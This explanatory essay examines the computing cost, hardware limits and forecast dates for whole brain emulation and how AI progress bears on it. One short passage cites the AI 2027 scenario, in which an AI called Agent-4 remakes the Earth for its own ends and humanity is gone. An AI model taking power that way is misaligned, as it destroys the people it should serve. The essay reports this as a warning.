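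As a step toward uploading, this simulation is mainly an engineering achievement. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, and the wiring comes from MRI scans plus random choices. The synapses never change, because the team judged there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules across the whole brain. Simulations with more realistic neurons are much smaller. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

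### How fast could an upload think?

A model that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds must compute each step within 100 microseconds to run in real time, and within 100/N microseconds to run N times faster.

| Speed | Time for each step | Distance light travels in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
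| 100 times | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |

Dividing 86 billion neurons among 20,000 chips puts 4.3 million on each chip. At about 345 operations per neuron, each chip must do 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 needs about 11 microseconds for this, even at half the usual numerical precision, which doubles its speed. Running at ten times real time allows only 10 microseconds per step, so that many chips couldn't do it even if messages were instant. Five times real time allows 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for delivering spikes and synchronizing the chips.

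Five times real time is possible but optimistic, because it assumes the chips work at their peak. At a third of peak, the neurons alone would take 34 microseconds, and the upload could not reach three times real time.

Adding chips speeds up a simulation by giving each chip fewer neurons to update, but the gains shrink as more are added. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes running their whole-brain model, they got 94 per cent of the ideal speed-up. With a model half the size on the same 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71 per cent, because each node had too little work to fill the time it spent waiting for messages.

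At 100 times real time, a step is slightly shorter than the 1.07 microseconds a message takes to make one hop across LineShine's network. But spikes also take time to travel through a brain. In the model by Feng and colleagues, the average spike arrives 76 steps after it leaves, so most messages could spend many steps in transit without being late. The shortest connections are harder to handle because some have a delay of only one step. Engineers would have to put the neurons they join on the same chip or very close together.

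At 1,000 times human speed, light covers only about 30 metres in a step, and signals in real cables cover less. A spike with a 76-step delay could still cross two kilometres, so the speed of light doesn't rule out an upload that thinks that fast. But no existing computer could run one, and Hanson's assumption of very fast uploads depends on hardware much denser and faster than today's.

### The price of an hour

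If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. An hour of an upload's work would cost that much if the chips ran it in real time, or $8,000 if they could run it five times faster. By comparison, a senior professional might cost an employer $200 an hour.

Closing a gap of 200 to 1 takes log₂(200), or about 7.6, halvings of cost. If costs halve every two years, the gap closes in about 15 years, in the early 2040s. If they halve every three years, it closes in about 23 years, close to 2050. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips, always at real-time speed.

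| Chips for one upload | Cost an hour today | Years to reach $200, halving every 2 years | Halving every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 13 | 20 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 15 | 23 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | 17 | 26 |
| 62,500 | $125,000 | 19 | 28 |

For an upload to compete with someone who earns $50 an hour, its running cost would have to halve twice more, which would take another four to six years. These dates are based only on the running cost, not on when anyone might learn to make an upload or what it would cost to have an AI do the same work.

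All the prices in the table assume software that nobody has written. Fudan's simulation used 14,012 chips and ran 65 times slower than a brain. At the same $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.8 million per simulated hour, for a much cruder model. Better software could bring a large one-off saving, but hardware improvements alone would take 26 to 39 years to cut the cost from $1.8 million to $200.

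The halving time is also uncertain. Memory speed grows 1.6-fold every two years, so it doubles in about three, and the slower column is the safer guide if memory remains the bottleneck. If the links between chips are the bottleneck instead, doubling takes about four years, and the $40,000 hour would take about 31 years to fall to $200.

Earlier forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. The more optimistic of the roadmap's two trends implied that $1 billion would buy 10^22 operations a second by about 2022, enough for the roadmap's third row. The supercomputer El Capitan, which set a speed record in 2024, performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million. That is over 3,000 times less computing per dollar than the trend implied. The roadmap's more cautious trend put the same milestone at about 2049.

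Electricity also has to get cheaper, or chips more efficient. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 20,000 of them at full power use 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that power costs $1,400 an hour, so even if the chips were free, an upload on today's hardware would cost seven times as much as the $200-an-hour professional.

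## When do forecasters expect the first human upload?

Published central estimates for the date of the first human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125. Many of these are for an emulation of a human brain in general. An upload has to keep one person's memories and character, so it could take longer. Cheaper chips will not make an upload possible without a working model of a human brain to run on them.

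### Sandberg's simulated futures

The forecast with the most explicit method comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each thing nobody knows, works out what would follow, and repeats this many times to see how often each result comes up. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, generated 100,000 imagined futures. In each one, the program does the following:

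1. It picks the level of detail a brain model needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. This sets how much computing power the emulation takes.
2. It picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It picks a curve for the future price of computing, fitted to historical data and levelling off in the end. The first year in which the budget buys enough power is the hardware date.
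4. It picks a year within the next 30 when research on scanning whole brains starts in earnest. Scanning then takes about 10 years, give or take 10. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model starts in the same year, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
5. It takes the latest of the three dates.

In symbols, T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience). Suppose research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 35, and the hardware becomes affordable in 2050. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2065, so the first emulation runs in 2065, 15 years after the hardware becomes affordable.

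A quarter of the successful runs produced an emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent produced one before 2040. In 20 per cent of all runs, computing never became good enough. Counting those runs as failures lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent, and by 2080 from 75 to 60 per cent. These figures do not account for the possibility that brain emulation is infeasible for some other reason, which Sandberg does not try to estimate.

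The results are sensitive to the computing data. With a different set of historical prices, the median date among successful runs moved earlier, to 2059, but the share of runs that never succeeded rose to 51 per cent. The overall chance of an emulation by 2059 was therefore only about 25 per cent.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objects to the levelling-off in the version with the 2059 median, where computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040 and project budgets never grow. He finds it very implausible that growing minds in wombs would always remain cheaper than computing them. Sandberg's later version also tries a curve with no floor, and the median moves later, to 2115, because a single steady curve follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster gains after 2000. Removing a pessimistic assumption therefore made the forecast fifty years later, which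 is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these medians.

Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The order affects how much warning people would get. If computing comes last, good emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, and computers would by then be cheap enough to run many copies.

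Sandberg says to treat his predictions with great caution because they mostly combine his own guesses. He assumed that serious research was equally likely to start in any year from 2014 to 2044, which gave an average start date of 2029. Nobody has yet started a project to scan a whole human brain, so the average is now about 2035. This would move the median date for the first emulation by less than six years, because computing is usually the last requirement to be met. His budget also covers only computers, although scanning a human brain could cost billions of dollars.

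### Why joint requirements come late

Suppose scanning, modelling and computing each have a 50 per cent chance, independently, of being ready by 2060. The chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, each must have about a 79 per cent chance of being ready, since 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.5. If each date follows a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 15 years, that happens around 2072. Someone who heard "2060" from an expert in each field, and took it as the median date for all three being ready, would be about twelve years too early.

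The same things can help or hold back several requirements at once, so the requirements are not independent. Suppose a well-funded future and a poorly funded one are equally likely. Each requirement has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by 2060 in the first, and a 20 per cent chance in the second. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all three is (0.8³ + 0.2³) ÷ 2, or 26 per cent. With perfect correlation it would be 50 per cent, which is the maximum because an emulation can't arrive before its slowest requirement. Competition for money could lower the joint chance, if a scanning project took funds that modellers needed.

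Alstott (2014) adds in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that brain emulation depends on. If an omitted technology develops slowly, it could delay emulation. In the independent case above, an omitted fourth requirement with a 50 per cent chance of being met would halve the overall probability to 6.25 per cent.

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) listed four technologies: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings. They were least sure whether anyone would develop tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around the technology would be cooperative or competitive. From these two uncertainties they drew four scenarios for 2063. In the one they thought most likely, brain emulation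 works by then and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

Eth and colleagues' date of 2063 is one year before Sandberg's median of 2064. The two forecasts support each other less than it might seem, because Eth and colleagues chose 2063 as the end of a fifty-year window, while Sandberg calculated his date.

### What neuroscientists expect

People who forecast uploading tend to find it interesting, so it helps to ask a wider group. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed two groups of neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The first group, mainly researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, gave 33 responses from 273 working email addresses (12.1 per cent). The second, drawn from the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, gave 279 responses from 3,830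 addresses (7.3 per cent). The first group were offered $75 and the second $20. Of the 312 respondents, 230 finished the survey.

The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from that of "the biological version on which it was based". For each species, participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that at least one member would have been emulated. The table shows the median answers.

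| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, so the typical respondent expected a gap of 59 years between that map and the first worm emulation. The date for the first human emulation is approximate because participants chose from a fixed list of years, which ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. People who expected a human emulation in 2112 or 2135 would both have rounded to 2125.

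The last option on the list was "Never". A median, unlike a mean, can include that answer because "Never" ranks after 2200. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents put the chance of a human emulation ever being achievable at less than 10 per cent.

Participants in the survey also judged whether emulation is possible in theory. They imagined that someone had preserved an animal's brain well and mapped its structure, but had recorded activity only from other animals of that species. They gave a median probability of 40 per cent that this would allow an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells before it died.

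These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates. A person who sees a 62 per cent chance that emulation is possible can't also be 90 per cent confident that it will exist by 2200. The medians may come from different people, and some participants may have been thinking of a method that doesn't start from a preserved brain. Others probably assumed that emulation is possible when they gave their dates. If many did, the even-odds date should be later than 2125, to allow for the chance that emulation never happens.

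Respondents also disagreed more than the median alone shows. On the easier question of whether a well-preserved brain would still hold enough information to decode some long-term memories, the median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The engram researchers had a lower median (30 per cent) than the conference group (50 per cent), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

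The three researchers who wrote the survey have a stake in its subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis means preserving people in the hope of later revival). Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. All three have co-written papers on brain preservation. They also wrote the background text that participants read before answering, which could have made emulation seem more plausible. On the other hand, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to respond, and the survey's date for the first human upload is about sixty years later than Sandberg's.

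The bigger weakness is that more than nine in ten of the people invited did not respond, and their views are unknown. Timing may also have mattered. The engram group's survey closed in September 2024, while most of the conference group were invited in October, when the whole fly brain map and the model based on it came out. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the fly model may have made people more optimistic.

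### Forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. In October 2025, its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, and the range shown beside it ran from January 2042 to 2207. The forecast had been March 2073 a month earlier, so it was fairly stable. These figures predate Eon's fly, and the 165-year range includes almost every other forecast in this field.

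Another question on the site asked how much it would cost to run the first emulation for an hour of its experience. The median answer was $7,620, which fits poorly with a date of 2073. A detailed model would cost around $40,000 an hour on today's chips, and if costs halved every three years, it would cost less than a dollar by then. The forecasters may expect hardware to improve more slowly, or a human emulation to need much more detail. But only 41 people answered the cost question, and they may not be the same people who forecast the date.

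The Manifold market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* stood at 38 per cent, though users bet play money and very few have traded on it. Sandberg's figure for the same year is lower, at 25 per cent even among successful runs. One commenter on the market, who links to the paper by Eth and colleagues as their own work, says they used to be much more optimistic about emulation arriving before AGI.

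### Schons, the Allen Institute and Eon

Schons gives a much earlier date than the forecasters on Metaculus. If emulation first works in an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and says the cost could be ten times as high and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

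In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons explains that a human brain is roughly a thousand times larger than a mouse brain, so emulating one for the same price would require costs to halve about ten times. If costs halve every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, that takes 20 years, and a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s would lead to a human one in the mid-2050s. A human emulation in the late 2040s would require costs to fall faster, as they did for DNA sequencing. Schons says that at a rate like that the gap might close in under a decade.

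A weaker assumption in the forecast is that software will be able to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and unproven, but his dates depend on it because, at current trends, he expects a way to record every neuron in a mouse brain to take 20 to 50 years, and in a human brain perhaps centuries. If the approach fails, cheaper scanning won't be enough to meet his dates.

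In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", with fly and zebrafish emulations possible in three to eight years. This should not count as an independent estimate, because the article is about the 2025 report that Schons led and quotes both him and Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who co-wrote the report.

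Eon's target is much more aggressive. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal. The neuroscientists' median for a mouse was 2065. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless Eon obtains a complete map much sooner, its emulation would have to rely largely on guessed wiring.

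### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil predicts the singularity by 2045, though people often misquote this as a prediction of uploads. On Science Friday, he said he was sticking with that date and described the singularity as being able to shift our awareness between our own brains and the cloud. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, explains that he expects brain–computer interfaces to add layers of virtual neurons to people's brains around 2045. A person with such an interface would still have a biological brain. According to the review, he suggests only that it may "one day" be possible to transfer someone's memories and personality to a digital medium.

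Kurzweil has made bolder forecasts elsewhere. At a 2019 conference, the host, George Gilder, asked him how soon it would be possible to collect everything in his brain. COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil* quotes his answer as "when we get to the 2030s". *Tech prophet who predicted the iPhone years in advance makes alarming forecasts*, a newspaper account of his 2024 book, says he expects copies of people by the 2040s.

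Kurzweil extrapolates exponential trends, above all the falling price of computing. That trend is reasonable evidence about the cost of running an upload, but much weaker evidence about when scientists will understand synapses well enough to make one. It also has no obvious bearing on how to get billions of robots safely through a person's capillaries.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 and four years later told an audience that a model of a human brain could be built within ten years. The project ended in 2024, according to Prosthetic Gods' *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*. Its biggest recent model covered only about 2 per cent of a rat's brain. Schons credits the project with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

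Markram carried his ambition into the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. The project did not produce an emulated human brain. That much money wasn't enough at a time when no one had mapped even a fly's brain.

The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011. Its published timetable called for people to control robot bodies with their minds by 2020 and move their living brains into artificial bodies by 2025, and for an artificial brain that could receive a person's mind by 2035. The 2025 deadline passed without any such brain transplant. No published forecast with a stated method supports the 2035 date for the upload itself.

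Even the hardware has taken longer than predicted. In the mid-2010s the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, in *Prediction is difficult, especially about the future*, noted that builders of brain-like chips expected to run billions of neurons in real time within three to four years. Intel's Hala Point passed one billion neurons in 2024.

Two older predictions have not yet reached their deadlines. The 2008 roadmap concluded that human brain emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology trends and investment continued, though computing has already fallen far behind the faster of the two trends it considered. In 2000, Kurzweil predicted brain-scanning robots within thirty years, which leaves about four years.

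All the deadlines that have passed were too early, but they are a biased sample, because people raising money for a project have reason to name a near date rather than one a century away. The missed deadlines are good evidence for doubting a project's own timetable, but weaker evidence against forecasts from people with no financial interest in uploading.

### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Central date for a human | What has to exist | Funding |
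|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Late 2040s if optimistic | A generic human brain emulation | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Sandberg | 2064, if feasible | One emulation running in real time | $1 million to $1 billion for computing |
| Metaculus | 2073 | A human brain emulated "in full" | Left to forecasters |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | Left to respondents |

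The forecasts in the first and last rows differ partly because they use different definitions of success. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people and to lack any one person's memories and personality. He calls the transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder" and gives no date for it. The neuroscientists had to imagine a copy that behaved just like a particular original, which is much closer to an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation as matching a brain's dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so the date depends on the level chosen. A researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute at MIT said there is no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

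Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) has a more practical test. The emulated human must be viable, meaning "functioning, lasting, sane, etc." An emulation that talked for a minute and then fell silent would fail. But a stable emulation of a generic person might pass, and that again would not be an upload.

Funding assumptions explain another part of the difference between forecasts. Schons assumes generous support for every intermediate step, including roughly $100 million for an insect or a young fish and $1 billion for a mouse. Nobody has promised that money. A forecast of what could happen with enough funding should give an earlier date than a forecast of what will happen, but readers often compare the two without accounting for this.

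The largest disagreement may be over AI. Sandberg's model does not include AI researchers. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps greatly, but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of work on tissue. The questions put to neuroscientists and Metaculus users don't specify how much AI will help, so each respondent has to decide.

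Metaculus users seem to expect AGI well before uploads, and put the chance that mind uploading comes first at 1 per cent. Hanson, by contrast, still believed as of 2024 that emulated people would come before other cheap AGI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* If the majority are right that AGI will come first, a median upload date of 2073 implies that uploading stays difficult even with AGI's help, that few people want to pay for it, or that many forecasters have not connected the two questions.

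A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, broadly accepts Schons's dates if AGI is not developed and investment stays at current levels. But its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and estimates that a human emulation would take at least about a year more. On those figures, a determined effort could produce one in the 2030s, earlier than any central date in the table.

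AI 2027, a detailed scenario about the development of advanced AI, shows why that might not be good news. In one of its endings, an AI called Agent-4 has remade the Earth for its own purposes and humanity is gone. Scans of human brains sit in a memory bank as relics, and the closing passage doesn't suggest that anyone runs them.

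## Will AI bring uploading forward or make it beside the point?

AI will probably do both. It can take over much of the computer work that uploading requires, which should bring the first upload closer. But the same progress will probably let AI outperform humans at most intellectual work before any upload exists. Uploads would then not be the first to surpass humans, and their value would have to come from something other than cheap labour.

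### AI since the forecasts

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. He produced it with the company's AI model, Claude, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September.

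Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's ability in abstract fields such as maths and coding doesn't extend far beyond them. Forecasting is some evidence that it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions about future events. They seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as when uploading would arrive if AGI came in 2030.

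Few people expected AI to improve this fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

Forecasts of uploading from before 2025 made even less allowance for AI. Sandberg's model left it out, and the neuroscientists answered their survey in autumn 2024, when AI could do far less research on its own. These forecasts' dates should probably move earlier, but by less than the speedup in mathematics would suggest. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas checking a brain model takes experiments on living tissue.

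### The work AI can take over

Tracing neurons is the clearest example because AI already does most of it. People used to colour in each cell by hand, image by image. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes how the company's flood-filling networks replaced that work and how another system, SegCLR, identifies cell types. Google demonstrated its methods in 2020 on a map of 25,000 neurons from the centre of a fly's brain.

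AI could also take over proofreading. At the best published rate, checking a map of a human brain would take about 18 billion hours. If AI did each hour's worth of checking for a dollar, the total would be $18 billion, and at ten cents it would be $1.8 billion. A government could afford either amount.

AI could also choose better experiments. Prinz and colleagues found 452,516 combinations of settings that gave their model of a lobster circuit a normal rhythm. If each experiment on the real circuit ruled out half of the remaining combinations, 19 experiments would be enough to leave only one, because 2^19 is about 524,000. If each ruled out only 1 per cent, it would take about 1,300. Real measurements are noisy and no experiment is this tidy, but the example shows how much choosing experiments well can reduce the number needed.

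Letting AI build the model itself is riskier. Engineers could use machine learning to fill in whatever the scan failed to record, training the missing parts until the model performs well. But a model can perform well in many ways, and most of them differ from how that person's brain worked. A model patched like this might resemble the person for half a minute, then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. The digital sphinx, which has a worm's wiring but walks like a fly, is an extreme case.

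### The work AI cannot skip

Suppose human scientists would need 20 years of analysis, programming and design to produce an upload, plus 10 years of waiting for tissue, animals and equipment. AI that did the first part 100 times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 10.2, less than a threefold speedup. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To do better, AI would have to reduce the number of physical steps or find ways to run them at the same time.

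**Tissue chemistry.** Preparing and imaging a one-millimetre block by repeated expansion takes roughly four to five days, mostly waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. A large laboratory can process thousands of blocks at once, but even a very intelligent AI could not make a stain diffuse much faster. If each block also needs an hour and a half of handling, 1.2 million blocks need 1.8 million hours, or about 1,000 full-time staff for a year. Robots could do this work, but they would have to be built first.

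Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature. Researchers can grow millions in parallel, but they must run experiments in sequence when the design of each depends on the result of the last. Five such experiments would take at least 5 to 15 months.

A team gets only one chance to scan a person, so it would want to test the whole process on mice first, and that might well take several attempts.

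**Microscopes.** Scanning a human brain would take one microscope about 16,000 years, even with faster optics, and shortening the scan would require proportionally more microscopes. The table uses a price of $200,000 per microscope, roughly that of today's fastest suitable light microscopes.

| Length of scan | Microscopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 6 months | 32,000 | $6.4 billion |
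| 3 months | 64,000 | $12.8 billion |
| 1 month | 192,000 | $38.4 billion |

### A year after AGI?

According to a rough estimate from 2026, the first human emulation would come at least about a year after AGI. Researchers would first learn enough about how neurons behave and change to build a working model. They would then test the model on mice, and scan a human only after it had passed. If everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, this might take six months. With some failures, it could easily take more than twelve.

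A year may be too short. The estimate assumes that tracing and proofreading will be almost free, and that AI will improve simulation methods far beyond what humans have managed. That would take a superintelligence, and an AGI that only matched human researchers might need years to become one. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the learning rules of neurons. Testing could also be slow. Checking whether an upload stays sane for a subjective year would take a year at real-time speed, or 73 days at five times that speed, about the fastest that current chips could run one. A careful team might insist on uploading monkeys before humans. It would also need a legal way to obtain a well-preserved human brain.

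The physical work, however, could start before AGI. If Schons is right that a full mouse map could take about five years, one might exist before AGI arrives. Factories could start making microscopes before the mouse tests ended, and a team willing to waste money could scan a human brain while still working on the model. AI might also replace some of the grown neurons with molecule-by-molecule simulations. These currently cost perhaps a thousand times more per measurement than the real experiment. Better algorithms could make them cheaper, whereas living cells will still take months to mature.

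A new kind of scanner could save more time than any of this, but it would still have to read petabytes of data unique to one person from more than a litre of tissue.

A year is therefore best read as a minimum for a project with enormous funding and very capable AI, and several years seems more likely. If nobody with that kind of money wants an upload, AGI could exist for much longer without one.

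### One upload or two thousand AIs

An upload running in real time would need about 20,000 H100s, which together cost $40,000 an hour to rent. If one running copy of a leading AI model takes 8 to 16 of these chips, the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. Future models may be much larger, but even if each copy needed 100 chips, the hardware could run 200 copies.

The difference is greater for a single piece of work. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At $10–30 per million tokens, an AI can write it for 3 to 9 cents. An upload that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000. The AI may use many more tokens to reason before it writes, but even if it used a million in total, the memo would cost $10–30, and the upload would still cost at least 4,000 times as much.

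Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would lower the cost of running both uploads and AIs. Even if an upload could match the cost of a $200-an-hour professional in the early 2040s, as calculated, employers might not hire one if an AI can do the job for a few dollars.

Much of the gap comes from the brain's design. Brains are made of living cells, which send signals slowly and can use only the learning rules their chemistry allows. Most of the brain's neurons lie outside the cortex, and many of them help to coordinate movement. An AI developer can leave out anything a task doesn't need, but leaving it out of an upload risks changing the person.

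The biological brain uses very little power. Emulating it is wasteful because it means reproducing cells step by step on chips designed for something else. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's tasks, by whatever method, amounts to the general-purpose arithmetic of about 15 H100s. With the right software, a machine might therefore do a person's work on less than a thousandth of the hardware needed for a faithful copy of that person.

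Uploads might still surpass biological humans, but this suggests that AI would do so first and stay ahead. An upload that ran five times faster than its original would outpace its former colleagues but still be slower than the AI systems that made it possible.

### Why make uploads anyway?

Some people will want a particular person to continue, often because they hope to survive their own death. AI can't substitute for that, even if it is smarter and does the same work for less money. At today's prices, though, running an upload continuously would cost $350 million a year. Running it for an hour a day and pausing it the rest of the time would cost $14.6 million a year. For continuous running to cost $35,000 a year, prices would have to fall 10,000-fold, which would take about 27 years if they halve every two years and 40 if they halve every three.

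Demand for uploads from other people is less secure, because a grieving family or a former employer might settle for an AI trained on the person's messages and recordings. Such an AI would be available sooner and cost almost nothing by comparison.

Some people who worry about AI safety would like to upload people they trust to supervise AI. Hardware would limit this too. AI 2027 forecast that the world would have about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and one per cent of that could run only 50 uploads. Small errors in an emulation might also alter the qualities that made the person trustworthy, and the errors could be hard to notice.

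Distillation, which means training a small neural network to reproduce what a large one does, might bring the cost down. If a distilled upload needed 20 chips instead of 20,000, it would cost $40 an hour, less than many professionals. The next few seconds of a person's behaviour are probably easy enough to distil, but how their beliefs change over several years is much harder, because the training data might have to come from running the full emulation for that long, at $350 million a year. That would also mean putting someone through years of experience merely to generate data. And a network trained only on behaviour could lose any memory that never came up in training, so the result might be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

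A halt to AI development would give uploads more time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. This is much less than a halt. Hanson's scenario, in which uploads come first, now seems to require either a halt or a long stall in AI.

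A halt to AI development could also slow uploading, which depends on AI for tracing and on huge numbers of chips. The most favourable case for uploads is a halt that begins once AI is good enough to help and lasts until the work is done. If the halt had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.95^12), but only a 16 per cent chance of lasting three. Finishing the work in 11 months instead of 12 would raise the chance of the halt lasting long enough only from 54 to 57 per cent.

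The best reply may be that a life doesn't have to be useful to an employer. People retire, and their friends don't value them less because a machine could have done their old job. If AI made a society rich enough, it could keep uploads running for their own sake. In that case, AI being better at most work would determine who pays for uploads, but it wouldn't make them pointless.

### What digital-minds experts expect

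Experts asked about consciousness rather than ability also expect AI to come first, though with less confidence that the AI would really be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey counted only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

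The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance of one existing was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Many participants had lowered their figures to allow for a catastrophe that might stop progress.

Caviola and Saad also asked about different types of system. Their term "brain simulations" includes whole brain emulations.

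| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

Participants thought an emulation, if built, would be the system most likely to be conscious, because it would reproduce the workings of something already known to be conscious. But machine-learning systems exist now and attract enormous investment, while several participants mentioned the poor record of large brain-simulation projects. The low figure for brain simulations covers only the chance that they come first, so it leaves open how likely uploads are to arrive later.

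The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, since the organisers recruited through research groups and contacts in the field. This could matter a lot, because the answers for 2040 varied widely between groups. The median was about 50 per cent among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15 per cent among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to be conclusive, and Todd's comparison shows that good general forecasters can be too cautious about AI. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the US public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience has an even chance of existing. That survey gives some support to the overall date, but it doesn't show that either group knows what consciousness requires.

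Participants were more confident about AGI, with 89 per cent thinking digital minds were unlikely to arrive before it. In a later commentary on the results, Caviola and Saad say that emulation is a long way off, but that AI-driven progress may bring it closer. Saad puts the chance that digital minds are possible at all at about 60 per cent, well below the survey median.

### Could emulation research help AI first?

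Uploading a mind requires getting nearly everything about the brain right, while an AI developer can use a single good idea. If researchers worked out exactly how one kind of neuron learns, a company could build that learning rule into an AI system the following month, perhaps decades before anyone had a complete model of a human brain. Some people oppose emulation research for this reason. They expect it to stop before it produces an upload, after making AI more powerful but no safer.

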